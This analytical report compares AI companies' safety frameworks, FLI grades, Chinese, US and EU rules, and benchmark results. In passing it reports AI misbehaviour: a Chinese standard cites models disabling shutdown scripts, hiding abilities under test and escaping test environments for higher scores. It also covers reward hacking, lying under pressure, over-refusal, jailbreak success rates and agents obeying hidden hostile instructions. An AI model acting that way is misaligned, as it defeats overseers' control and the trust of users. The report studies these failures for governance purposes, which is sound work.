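Meta sorts its models into three levels of risk, according to FLI. A model is "moderate or lower" if it couldn't contribute substantially to any of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has described, and "high" if releasing it could. It is "critical" if continuing to develop it could, or if releasing it would enable an attack that nobody could otherwise carry out and Meta had no way to reduce the risk.

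For most cyberattack scenarios, Meta explains how it assigns a risk level. Models first take a set of simple challenges, and those that score below a fixed threshold are rated "moderate or lower". The rest move on to a harder set. For chemical and biological weapons, FLI found only a commitment to combine automated tests, red-teaming (testers trying to make a model behave harmfully) and studies with people, without performance thresholds or named benchmarks.

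This omission is awkward because Meta told the public that Muse Spark had reached the "high" level for chemical and biological risk before safeguards were added, but did not show where that level begins. Reviewers praised the framework's threat modelling (its account of how an attack might unfold) but found its treatment of chemical and biological risk inadequate.

Meta's framework also covers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or beyond repair. One reviewer objected that the framework "narrows what counts as in-scope risk". For example, a model that made an existing kind of attack much cheaper might not qualify.

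Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to release a model. The board oversees compliance, but the framework gives the board no stated power to stop a release and does not provide for an audit. Meta's C- therefore reflects a detailed description of risks more than any check on the people who accept them.

### Why reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding"

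The grading sheet on safety frameworks describes an outdated version of xAI's policy, the *Risk Management Framework* last updated on 20 August (xAI, 2025). xAI published an updated version, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, on 30 December (xAI, 2025), five months before FLI stopped collecting evidence.

The December version sets two numerical limits for deploying a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in a biology and chemistry set that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. To address the risk of loss of control, it must also have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

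The reviewers' complaint is that, as FLI writes, "no procedure connects threshold breaches to deployment decisions". In the August version, xAI listed safeguards such as safety training and filters, but didn't tie any of them to a threshold. It didn't say who decides on a release, and it had no advisory, audit or oversight body. It also argued that the benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". The limit therefore constrains xAI very little, because the company can override it without naming anyone who would have to justify the decision.

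xAI has a partial answer. In December it called both numbers its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", which does connect them to the decision to release. The reviewers' wording is therefore a little too strong for that version. But xAI didn't explain, beside either limit, what it would do if a model failed.

The limits are also loose, since a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would pass. FLI notes that deception and manipulation both increased in Grok 4.1, and xAI's rule would allow such an increase as long as the rate of lying stayed below half.

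The biology limit has a different weakness. It measures how often the safeguards fail but not how much the model knows. A model with only textbook knowledge and one that could guide a novice through an attack would both pass if they answered 1 restricted question in 25, although a single answer from the second could do far more harm.

xAI did better at identifying what to block. With SecureBio, the RAND think tank and others, it worked out the steps at which someone making a biological or chemical weapon would most need help, and it runs filters that look for conversations about them. Reviewers gave xAI some credit for this threat modelling. In the August version, FLI found nothing similar for other kinds of risk.

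xAI (2026) rewrote the framework again on 30 June, four weeks after FLI's cut-off. Evaluations are now "a precondition for release of our models for public use", and xAI promises to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. It has also added harmful manipulation to its main risks. This answers part of the reviewers' criticism.

However, the sections on assessing and accepting risk no longer include either numerical limit or name any benchmarks. xAI mentions "risk tiers" there without defining them. An outsider could have compared a model card with the old limits, loose as they were. The new commitment is firmer, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether xAI has kept it.

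The revision also shows how quickly these documents go out of date. In December, xAI relied on its models' ordinary refusals to prevent cyberattacks, because outside testers had found the models less able than a human professional. By June, it warned that frontier models could already meaningfully help attackers find targets and develop exploits, and it had added filters and monitoring to its list of protections.

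### The four companies without a framework

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have signed a set of safety commitments from CAICT, the research institute under China's industry ministry. According to FLI, signatories agree to define realistic baselines for risk, appoint someone to lead on safety, and do more to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields". The commitments don't require thresholds that would stop a release.

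Mistral has signed a more demanding pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul. Its signatories agree to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep the risk below those thresholds. Mistral had published no such thresholds by June 2026. Its missing framework is harder to excuse than DeepSeek's because Mistral agreed to do most of what a framework requires.

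FLI gave reviewers both sets of commitments, and signing them raised the companies' scores slightly, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic". The reviewers gave more weight to safety staff, which is why Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- and the other two an F. Z.ai told FLI that its Safety Center has at least ten technical employees, who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers to catch harmful content. Z.ai evidently has safety expertise, but these employees protect its current product, and a framework mostly describes what the company would do with a more dangerous one.

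Chinese companies have done more safety work since June. In October 2026, Wagner and Lindblad's *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance, which FLI doesn't grade. It also covered DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. Such work could improve a company's grade for research or risk assessment, but it doesn't replace a framework, in which the company would have to commit in advance to how it would respond to a bad test result.

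### How the companies report biological and chemical testing

Looking at one danger across all system cards is the clearest way to compare them. Every company that FLI grades could test whether its model helps people make biological or chemical weapons, and the leaders all publish results.

Meta's tests for Muse Spark take up 19 pages of its safety report, going by the page ranges FLI cites. The equivalent section for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 takes up 11. Besides the released model, Meta tested a version trained to be helpful without refusing, which shows what an attacker might get by defeating the safeguards.

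Meta ran the most sensitive tests on isolated computers without external tools, so those results are a lower-bound estimate of what the model can do. Readers can dispute the risk level Meta assigned before safeguards or the one it assigned after them. For instance, they might accept that the model was "high" risk without safeguards but doubt that Meta's filters reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

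xAI's results for Grok 4.1 fill about two pages, which also cover hacking. Its biology and chemistry tests include general knowledge, finding errors in laboratory protocols, understanding scientific papers, and genetic cloning. xAI compared the scores with those of other models and, on some tests, of people. It also tested the model with its safeguards removed. FLI summarises the results as broadly similar to those for Grok 4.

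xAI doesn't assign a risk level to these results. A reader learns that Grok 4.1 is about as capable as Grok 4, but not whether xAI considers either of them dangerous without safeguards. The omission follows from its framework, which limited how often a model may answer restricted questions and set no limit on what it may be able to do.

FLI records that Z.ai released the same version of GLM 5 that went through its final safety evaluations, but it found no details of those evaluations. They may have tested for biological danger, or only for offensive content and jailbreaks. FLI found no information at all for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

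In a human uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model. None of the nine companies ran one on its flagship. Anthropic had run such trials with Claude Opus 4.6, and a laboratory had included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in one that involved real lab work. These trials matter because a model can do well on written questions about virology and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Meta and xAI are ahead of the other four in reporting what their models know, but no company has shown how much its current flagship would help an attacker.

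### What SemiAnalysis counted

The index covers one flagship model per company. SemiAnalysis's October 2026 study, *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, covers models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine are the three Chinese companies in the index, plus ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
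| All releases | 857 | 100% |
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

According to China Economic Review, SemiAnalysis counted a release as having a result only if it could match a published safety evaluation to that specific model. A general safety policy or a confidential filing with a regulator would not qualify. By these figures, 13 releases had some safety disclosure but no result that met this test.

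SemiAnalysis gave every release the same weight, whether a small variant or a flagship, which makes the overall rate look worse than the rate for important models. If the count includes most of Alibaba's 460 or more Qwen models, Alibaba accounts for about half of the 857 releases. Equal weighting may also help explain why start-ups did better than large companies in the study, since a start-up with a few major models has fewer minor ones to document.

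The starting date also lowers the rate, because models from 2021 and 2022 were far less capable than current ones and few people would expect a biological weapons test for them. But the rule is more generous than FLI's in one respect. It covers safety evaluations in general, so a score for avoiding offensive answers might count even if the company never tested for catastrophic misuse.

Even so, only 9 of the 31 results were available by launch day, which is not good. In the other 22 cases, people could use the model before they could see its result.

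The 3.6% rate is low, but there is no Western count to compare it with. Western companies also release small models and variants with little documentation, and they might score 5% or 50% under the same rule. Their score would depend largely on whether a company that publishes one report for a whole family of models gives separate results for each size.

### How Western releases compare

A few of the main releases from Meta, xAI and Mistral allow a rough comparison.

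| Model | Release | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | Model card in August 2025 |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | Model card the same month |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | No dangerous-capability results by June 2026 |
| Meta's Muse Spark | April 2026 | Detailed safety report by June 2026 |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Model card at release, full evaluation report still to come |

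xAI published Grok 4's card about six weeks after the model, in the same month as the framework that FLI's reviewers later read. Under SemiAnalysis's rule, Grok 4 would count as a release with a safety result, but not as one with a result by launch. Late safety results are therefore not only a Chinese habit.

Four of these five models, all made by Meta or xAI, have published safety results. FLI credits no published dangerous-capability results for the three Chinese flagships in the index. Mistral's record looks similar to the Chinese companies'.

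The list is also too short and selective to compare with SemiAnalysis's 3.6%. It leaves out updates such as Muse Spark 1.1, newer models such as Grok 4.5, and the kind of small models that lower the Chinese rate. A fair comparison would apply the same counting rule to everything Meta, xAI and Mistral have released since 2021. The five releases do show that a Western company outside the top three can publish results for a major model, but doesn't always do so on time.

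### Whether haste explains thin documents

Rapid release could make safety documents worse, because testing takes time. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open before its full evaluation report was ready, and xAI launched Grok 4 without a model card. Z.ai released GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 between February and June 2026, which left little time to study one model before working on the next.

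But haste explains late safety documents much better than missing ones, because a company that was only short of time at launch could publish its results later. SemiAnalysis found 22 releases with results that came after launch and 813 with no safety disclosure at all, some of them several years old. A company in a constant race might never go back to an old model, but it would then be choosing to have its staff work on other things.

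The leaders also release models quickly. Anthropic described the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and by June it had also released Opus 4.7, which had a system card of more than 80 pages, and Fable 5. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol less than four weeks after FLI stopped collecting evidence on GPT 5.5. Anthropic and OpenAI have more money and staff than Mistral or Z.ai, but their record shows that a company can release models quickly and still publish long system cards.

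In June 2026, FLI judged Mistral on a model released the previous December, so the company had six months after launch to publish test results.

A safety framework depends even less on the release schedule, because a company writes it once and revises it occasionally. xAI's August 2025 framework is roughly ten pages long, and Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai could each write one that long without delaying a model. Keeping the promises in a framework would take more work than writing it, which may be a reason not to make them.

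Being behind the leaders could instead explain both the haste and the thin documents. A company that is behind has reason to hurry, sees testing as less urgent, and usually has less money for it. Chinese labs have the further burden of spending engineering time on adapting models to Chinese-made chips, as Graylin and colleagues point out.

This explanation fits Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai reasonably well, but not Meta. Meta was also trying to catch up after the failure of Llama 4. It released Muse Spark in April, version 1.1 in July and open weights for version 1.2 in October, yet it published the most detailed safety report of the six. Money helped, but Alibaba is also rich and published no such report for Qwen 3.5 Max.

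Meta's results also weaken the argument that companies with less capable models than the leaders have little to test for. Muse Spark wasn't the most capable model, yet Meta rated it "high" risk without safeguards. Similar general capability doesn't guarantee similar knowledge of weapons, but Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max is close enough to Muse Spark 1.2 that Alibaba has good reason to run the same tests.

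Companies that are behind probably face less pressure to document their work, and rushed releases make the documents late. But whether the six companies write them at all seems to have depended more on what management wanted or what outsiders required. Legal duties may explain part of the American lead, though Meta and xAI both had frameworks before California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026.

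## Whether law and government expectations explain the difference

A Chinese developer must assess its model's security and file with a regulator before offering a chatbot to the public. No American state requires this, and the European Union leaves the decision to release a model to the company. A shortage of regulation therefore can't explain the low Chinese grades. But Chinese regulators mostly check things the Future of Life Institute (FLI) doesn't grade, and they don't publish the assessments they receive.

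### What a Chinese developer must do before a launch

The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Under these and some older rules, a developer must register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and carry out a security assessment. It must also keep records of where its training data came from and train the model to refuse certain requests. Since 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

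Developers take the assessment method from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, so ignoring it carries no penalty of its own. But regulators consult it when they judge whether a company has met the binding rules, and a company that falls short of the standard can be judged not to have met them. FLI therefore calls it a "de facto compliance benchmark".

The 2024 version, TC260-003, requires a developer to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, such as inciting subversion of the state, ethnic discrimination, and violations of copyright or privacy. Testers try a sample of at least 1,000 on the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing with a model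 that refuses to discuss China at all.

Regulators also enforce the rules on content. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that CAC punished several apps for labelling violations, including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to labelling and to new rules for particular sectors.

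### What the assessment leaves out

A model can pass this assessment without anyone checking whether it could help make a biological weapon. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so the rules don't cover the internal use that FLI examines under existential safety.

Local rules add little. Shenzhen requires companies to assess high-risk AI in advance but doesn't specify which risks. FLI notes that the rule doesn't apply to Z.ai in Beijing or to DeepSeek and Alibaba in Zhejiang province. Most local AI rules exist to promote the industry, and a company that ignores them is more likely to lose subsidies or computing vouchers than to pay a fine.

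The closest thing to a Chinese rule on dangerous capabilities is a draft of a recommended standard from Shanghai for testing multimodal models. It lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception, and self-replication or self-improvement, which is nearly the same as FLI's list of priorities. But its article on what to test covers only cyberattacks, such as writing malicious code or phishing emails. Developers following the standard would also have to report their methods, analyse false positives and negatives, and suggest improvements. If published, such a report would resemble a system card.

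Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) says China already has a gate for model releases. That seems right, because CAC reviews public services before launch. The review mainly checks content for now, but CAC could add tests for biological or cyber risks. American states have no equivalent, although the federal government can intervene in other ways. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release.

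### Framework 2.0 and Framework 3.0

Chinese officials write about extreme risks, most fully in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, produces it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and has published a new version every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as a way for CAC to keep its influence over AI policy.

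When FLI's panel graded the companies, the current version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework was 2.0, from September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to Do About Them* (2025), Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment describe TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body. They found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control, alongside the Communist Party's usual focus on information content. TC260 warned about the spread of knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and called on developers to test regularly whether their models might escape control.

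TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September, three months after FLI stopped collecting evidence. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. The committee also recognises that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that its maker can't update every copy. It criticises closed models too, because outsiders can hardly audit them.

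In July, Graylin and colleagues reported that people close to the regulators still equated safety with security and control of information. Framework 3.0 suggests that the people who write Chinese standards now have a broader view, whatever regulators enforce. Its opening principles call for timely action against risks to human survival, and for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI under human control. But the committee still calls innovation the first priority, and it lists foreign export controls among the security risks to AI.

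A company that ignores the framework breaks no law. FLI classes version 2.0 as policy guidance, which works through subsidies, government contracts and the expectation of later rules. Version 3.0 appears to have the same status. A company that had followed the advice in version 2.0 and published the results would probably have got better grades for risk assessment, but none of the three Chinese companies published such results.

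China may later introduce binding rules. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warn about. In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) described planned standards aimed partly at loss of control, but found no timetable for them. A state-led safety benchmark announced in July addresses more conventional concerns, such as data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

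### The duties on Meta, xAI and Mistral

American and European rules deal with extreme risks directly, but they differ in how much a company has to make public.

| Rules | Start | Main duty on extreme risks | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it, and summarise risk assessments for each new frontier model | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar | The public |
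| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | The public |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Evaluate and reduce systemic risks | The EU's AI Office, and the public in some cases |
| China's Interim Measures | August 2023 | None specified | No one, as there is no such duty |

SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The New York and Illinois laws require much the same.

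New York will also require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the Illinois audits are the first that any state has required. These laws mainly require disclosure, so a company can publish a weak safety plan and still comply.

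The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Mills reports that the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the deadlines for a separate category of high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In the safety chapter, signatories commit to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" for systemic risks. When the European Commission listed the signatories in August 2025, Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta had refused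 to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were not on that list. But the Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, including an open model if it carries systemic risk. The three companies may therefore have some of the same duties as Mistral, so European law is relevant to their grades as well as Chinese law.

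Whether a company signed the code is a poor predictor of what it publishes. Meta rejected the code but has the most detailed safety documents of the six low-graded companies. Mistral accepted all of it but has not published a safety framework or any results from dangerous-capability tests of its flagship model.

### Whether deadlines produced the frameworks

FLI observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks "as US/EU compliance deadlines near". The dates of xAI's revisions fit this well. The December 2025 version came out two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and its new title, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, closely matches the law's term, "frontier AI framework". The June 2026 version came out about a month before the Commission gained the power to impose fines, and it added harmful manipulation, one of four risks that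 signatories of the code's safety chapter must assess.

Meta added loss of control to its framework in April 2026. California law counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, so the law may have prompted the change. Meta's new leadership takes extreme risks more seriously, which could also explain it.

However, SB 53 can't be why Meta and xAI first wrote frameworks. Both companies published theirs in February 2025, xAI in draft, and California's governor didn't sign the law until that September. A more likely cause is the voluntary Seoul pledge of May 2024, whose signatories promised to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

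Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed the same pledge but still had no published framework in June 2026. The government-brokered pledge therefore seems to have worked on two American companies but not on a French or a Chinese one. Four companies are too few to show that nationality made the difference. But Z.ai wasn't simply following a different custom, since it had promised to follow the Western one.

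Mistral's case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that regulation leads companies to publish. Part of the explanation may be that the EU couldn't yet fine Mistral when FLI collected its evidence. The wording of the code may matter more, because signatories must give their framework to the AI Office but have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral might have submitted a framework without publishing it. It didn't answer FLI's survey, so the panel couldn't tell.

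The AI Act did not by itself lead Mistral to publish a safety framework that graders could read. If Mistral has such a framework, it got an F for safety frameworks because it showed its work to a regulator and not to the public, an explanation people usually suggest for Chinese companies. If it has no framework, neither the AI Act nor a signed commitment was enough to make it write one.

I think the law explains the timing and content of recent American updates better than it explains which companies have frameworks. A duty to publish should still matter from now on, because without it Meta and xAI could withdraw any document that became inconvenient.

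Requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, as SB 53 does, may also encourage them to promise less, because they then have less to breach. After the law took effect, Meta softened its commitments to stop development or withhold a model. xAI also dropped its two numerical limits. FLI's reviewers put more of the blame on competition, since several of the leading companies now make their promises depend on what rivals do. The public documents don't show whether the law or competition mattered more.

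### Whether Chinese rules raised the grades

FLI attributes the Chinese companies' ratings more to regulation than to "independent safety leadership". If so, their best grades should be in the domains that Chinese rules cover. The two clearest overlaps are labelling, which is relevant to the watermarking indicator in the current harms domain, and incident reporting, which is an indicator in the information sharing domain.

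| Company | Current harms | Information sharing | Best grade in the other four domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | C- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | D- | D- | F |
| Meta | D- | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| Mistral | F | D- | F |

All three Chinese companies did best in those two domains. Meta did best in safety frameworks, the subject of the Californian law, and xAI's grade there equalled its best. This fits the idea that companies do best at what their home governments ask for.

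This is far from proof that law explains the difference. Four of the nine indicators in the current harms domain are safety benchmarks, and reviewers praised Alibaba Cloud's results on them. Meta and xAI lost credit in that domain for scandals unrelated to labelling. Mistral's only grade above an F was in information sharing, and Chinese law did not contribute to it.

The direct effect of labelling and incident reporting is also small. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally, a company that got full marks on both instead of none would gain 0.15 points overall. That is about as large as DeepSeek's lead over Mistral, but about a sixth of Z.ai's score of 0.88. Regulation could account for most of the Chinese companies' scores only if reviewers gave credit for it more widely, perhaps including for the companies' help in drafting standards, which reviewers commended in the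 previous edition.

Regulation also can't explain why the Chinese companies differ from one another. The same national rules apply to all three, yet Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored about 0.4 points above DeepSeek. Chinese law sets a minimum, and nothing in FLI's notes on it suggests that companies are barred from testing or publishing more. Z.ai says it already tests its models for scheming, which no Chinese rule requires.

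A Chinese version of SB 53 would probably raise Chinese developers' safety grades, but it might not raise them much. Suppose it led Z.ai to publish about as much as xAI, and reviewers then gave Z.ai xAI's grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks. Z.ai's overall score would rise by less than 0.27 points and still be well below Google DeepMind's 2.01. To gain more, Z.ai would have to publish better safety work than xAI's, and a disclosure law can't guarantee that.

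### Notes for the reviewers and filings they can't read

To make the comparison fairer, FLI's notes on Chinese regulation sort the rules into five groups: binding national rules, binding local rules, recommended standards, drafts, and policy guidance. For each group, FLI describes how companies respond and what happens if they don't comply.

For risk assessment, FLI tells reviewers that the national rules and technical standards are "not applicable" and gives them the Shanghai draft and Framework 2.0 instead. For Summer 2026, it also added American state laws to its notes on the EU code so reviewers could compare what different governments expect. FLI says it applied the same search methods and standards of evidence to every company.

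These steps address reviewers' unfamiliarity with Chinese rules, but they don't reveal what a company filed. The CAC publishes lists of registered services but not their security assessments, so a reviewer can see that a company met the official minimum but not how far it exceeded it. The main Chinese chatbots have all registered, so the lists don't help distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

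People who defend the Chinese companies can fairly object that this work earns little credit, though the objection is weakest for risk assessment, where the companies did worst. If CAC published every filing, reviewers would learn a great deal about political content, discrimination, privacy and refusals, and might raise some grades for current harms or information sharing. But the filings would contain results on biological weapons or loss of control only if a company had gone beyond what the assessment requires, so the three Fs for risk assessment would probably remain.

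Some companies may have gone further. FLI's survey let them say so without releasing the filing itself, but of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai took that opportunity.

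## How the models behave in tests and in use

Tests of the models are a useful check on the grades because the results don't depend on what a company publishes. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave its reviewers results from four sets of benchmarks. The low-graded companies differ much more on these benchmarks than their documents would suggest.

### The four sets of benchmarks

Stanford's HELM Safety averages a model's scores on five tests, most of which measure whether the model refuses harmful requests. One of them, BBQ, tests for social stereotypes with multiple-choice questions. Another, XSTest, checks whether a model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

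AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, has 5,694 requests covering 314 kinds of risk named in regulations and company policies. A model's score is the share of requests it appropriately refuses. TrustLLM combines more than 30 datasets on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, averages scores from six tests, which include hazardous virology questions and pressure to lie. Lower scores are better on its scale, while the best possible score on the other three scales is 1.

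| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max preview | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Z.ai's GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |
| *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7* | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
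| *OpenAI's GPT-5.5* | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro* | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |

For Alibaba Cloud, xAI and Z.ai, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used results from newer models than the flagships it graded. It had no results for Meta's Muse Spark. The closest substitute is the score for Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick in FLI's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), which was 0.91, ahead of DeepSeek's R1 at 0.87 and xAI's Grok 4 at 0.84. That score is weak evidence about Muse Spark, because Meta built the newer model after reorganising its AI work.

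The scores don't group by country. Alibaba's model has the highest HELM Safety score in the table and Z.ai's has the highest AIR-Bench score, while Mistral's ranks last on all four measures. All three Chinese models beat Grok on AIR-Bench, though DeepSeek by only 0.01.

### Why Alibaba Cloud did well

One reviewer called Alibaba Cloud "stronger than expected" on benchmarks. Chinese regulation may be part of the reason, because the official assessment includes a refusal test, and HELM Safety and AIR-Bench also mostly measure whether a model refuses plainly harmful requests. But DeepSeek has to meet the same rules and scored lower on both benchmarks. Alibaba also runs its Max models on its own servers, where extra filters may help.

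Alibaba's average from the Center for AI Safety looks better than it should because Alibaba has no result for the test of AI agents under attack. The other four low-graded companies with results scored between 76 and 91 on that test, which was the worst or second-worst result for each of them. Leaving it out for every company, the averages are 38.5 for xAI, 50.3 for Z.ai, 54.1 for DeepSeek, 56.3 for Alibaba and 64.9 for Mistral, which makes Alibaba slightly worse than DeepSeek.

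### Why Mistral and DeepSeek did badly

Mistral's model refused only 40% of the requests on AIR-Bench. It did worst on system and operational risks, which include cyberattacks, with a score of 0.21. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, an older comparison covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, found that attacks succeeded 96% of the time against Mistral Small and 2% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Mistral leaves many safety controls to its customers, which may partly explain these results.

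DeepSeek's results are better than reviewers' comments suggest. FLI says DeepSeek and Mistral perform significantly worse than the other companies, but DeepSeek scores within 0.01 of Z.ai on HELM Safety and TrustLLM, and far above Mistral on AIR-Bench.

Its HELM Safety score may also be too low because of how the bias test BBQ is scored. An answer counts only if it exactly matches the expected one, so a model can fail by giving the right answer in the wrong form. DeepSeek scored 0.49 on BBQ, Mistral 0.14 and Google 0.00. In late 2025, every model FLI listed had scored at least 0.93. Google's model is unlikely to have become completely biased in half a year, and Mistral's score is lower than it would get by guessing among three options.

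Google's overall HELM Safety score of 0.87 matches the average of its other four tests, so someone apparently left its zero out. DeepSeek's and Mistral's averages include their BBQ scores. Without BBQ, DeepSeek would rise to about 0.89, slightly above Google, and Mistral to about 0.81. Z.ai would come last with about 0.77. (Google's AIR-Bench score also looks wrong, because 0.77 is lower than all four of the category scores it is supposed to summarise.)

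Z.ai did poorly on XSTest, scoring 0.46, while every other low-graded company with a result scored at least 0.90. Its model GLM 5.1 had the highest refusal rate on AIR-Bench, so it may refuse too much, including harmless requests. Over-refusal can't fully explain the results, because the model also did worse than Alibaba's and xAI's at refusing the openly harmful requests in HELM Safety.

### Virology, lying and agents under attack

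Three of the Center for AI Safety's tests relate most closely to the extreme risks that FLI's reviewers worry about. The first uses expert-level virology questions that specialists judged too dangerous to answer. The second, MASK, measures how often a model lies under pressure. The third measures how vulnerable AI agents are to malicious users and to hostile instructions hidden in the material they work with. Lower scores are better on all three.

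| Company | Dangerous virology questions | Lying under pressure | Agents under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 43.9 | 48.3 | 90.1 |
| Z.ai | 98.4 | 15.8 | 75.8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 99.5 | 38.5 | – |
| DeepSeek | 100 | 32.6 | 90.9 |
| Mistral | 100 | 58.6 | 90.9 |
| *Anthropic* | 42.3 | 17.1 | 44.5 |
| *OpenAI* | 84.0 | 9.9 | 41.5 |
| *Google DeepMind* | 99.5 | 53.8 | 68.0 |

The three Chinese models refused almost none of the virology questions, but this weakness is not peculiar to China. Mistral's model refused none, and Google's refused almost none, although Google DeepMind has a detailed safety framework. Chinese rules don't ask developers to test for biological weapons, which might explain the Chinese results but not the other two.

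xAI did about as well as Anthropic on virology, which fits with its filters for biological and chemical weapons. In this case, a company's documents do seem to match what its model does. The lying test is less flattering. Grok 4.3's 48.3 would just have met the limit of 50% that xAI had set for itself in December 2025, while Z.ai, with no published limit, scored 15.8.

### What government testers found

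The US government's CAISI evaluated several DeepSeek models in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.

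The American models in that evaluation came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and CAISI tested nothing from Meta, xAI or Mistral. Its results therefore show that DeepSeek was far behind the leaders, but not that it was behind because it is Chinese. FLI's HELM results from November 2025 suggest that a wider comparison might have found low scores outside China too. On HarmBench, the part of HELM Safety that measures resistance to jailbreaks, DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.47 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.40. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.66, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while OpenAI and Anthropic both scored above 0.9.

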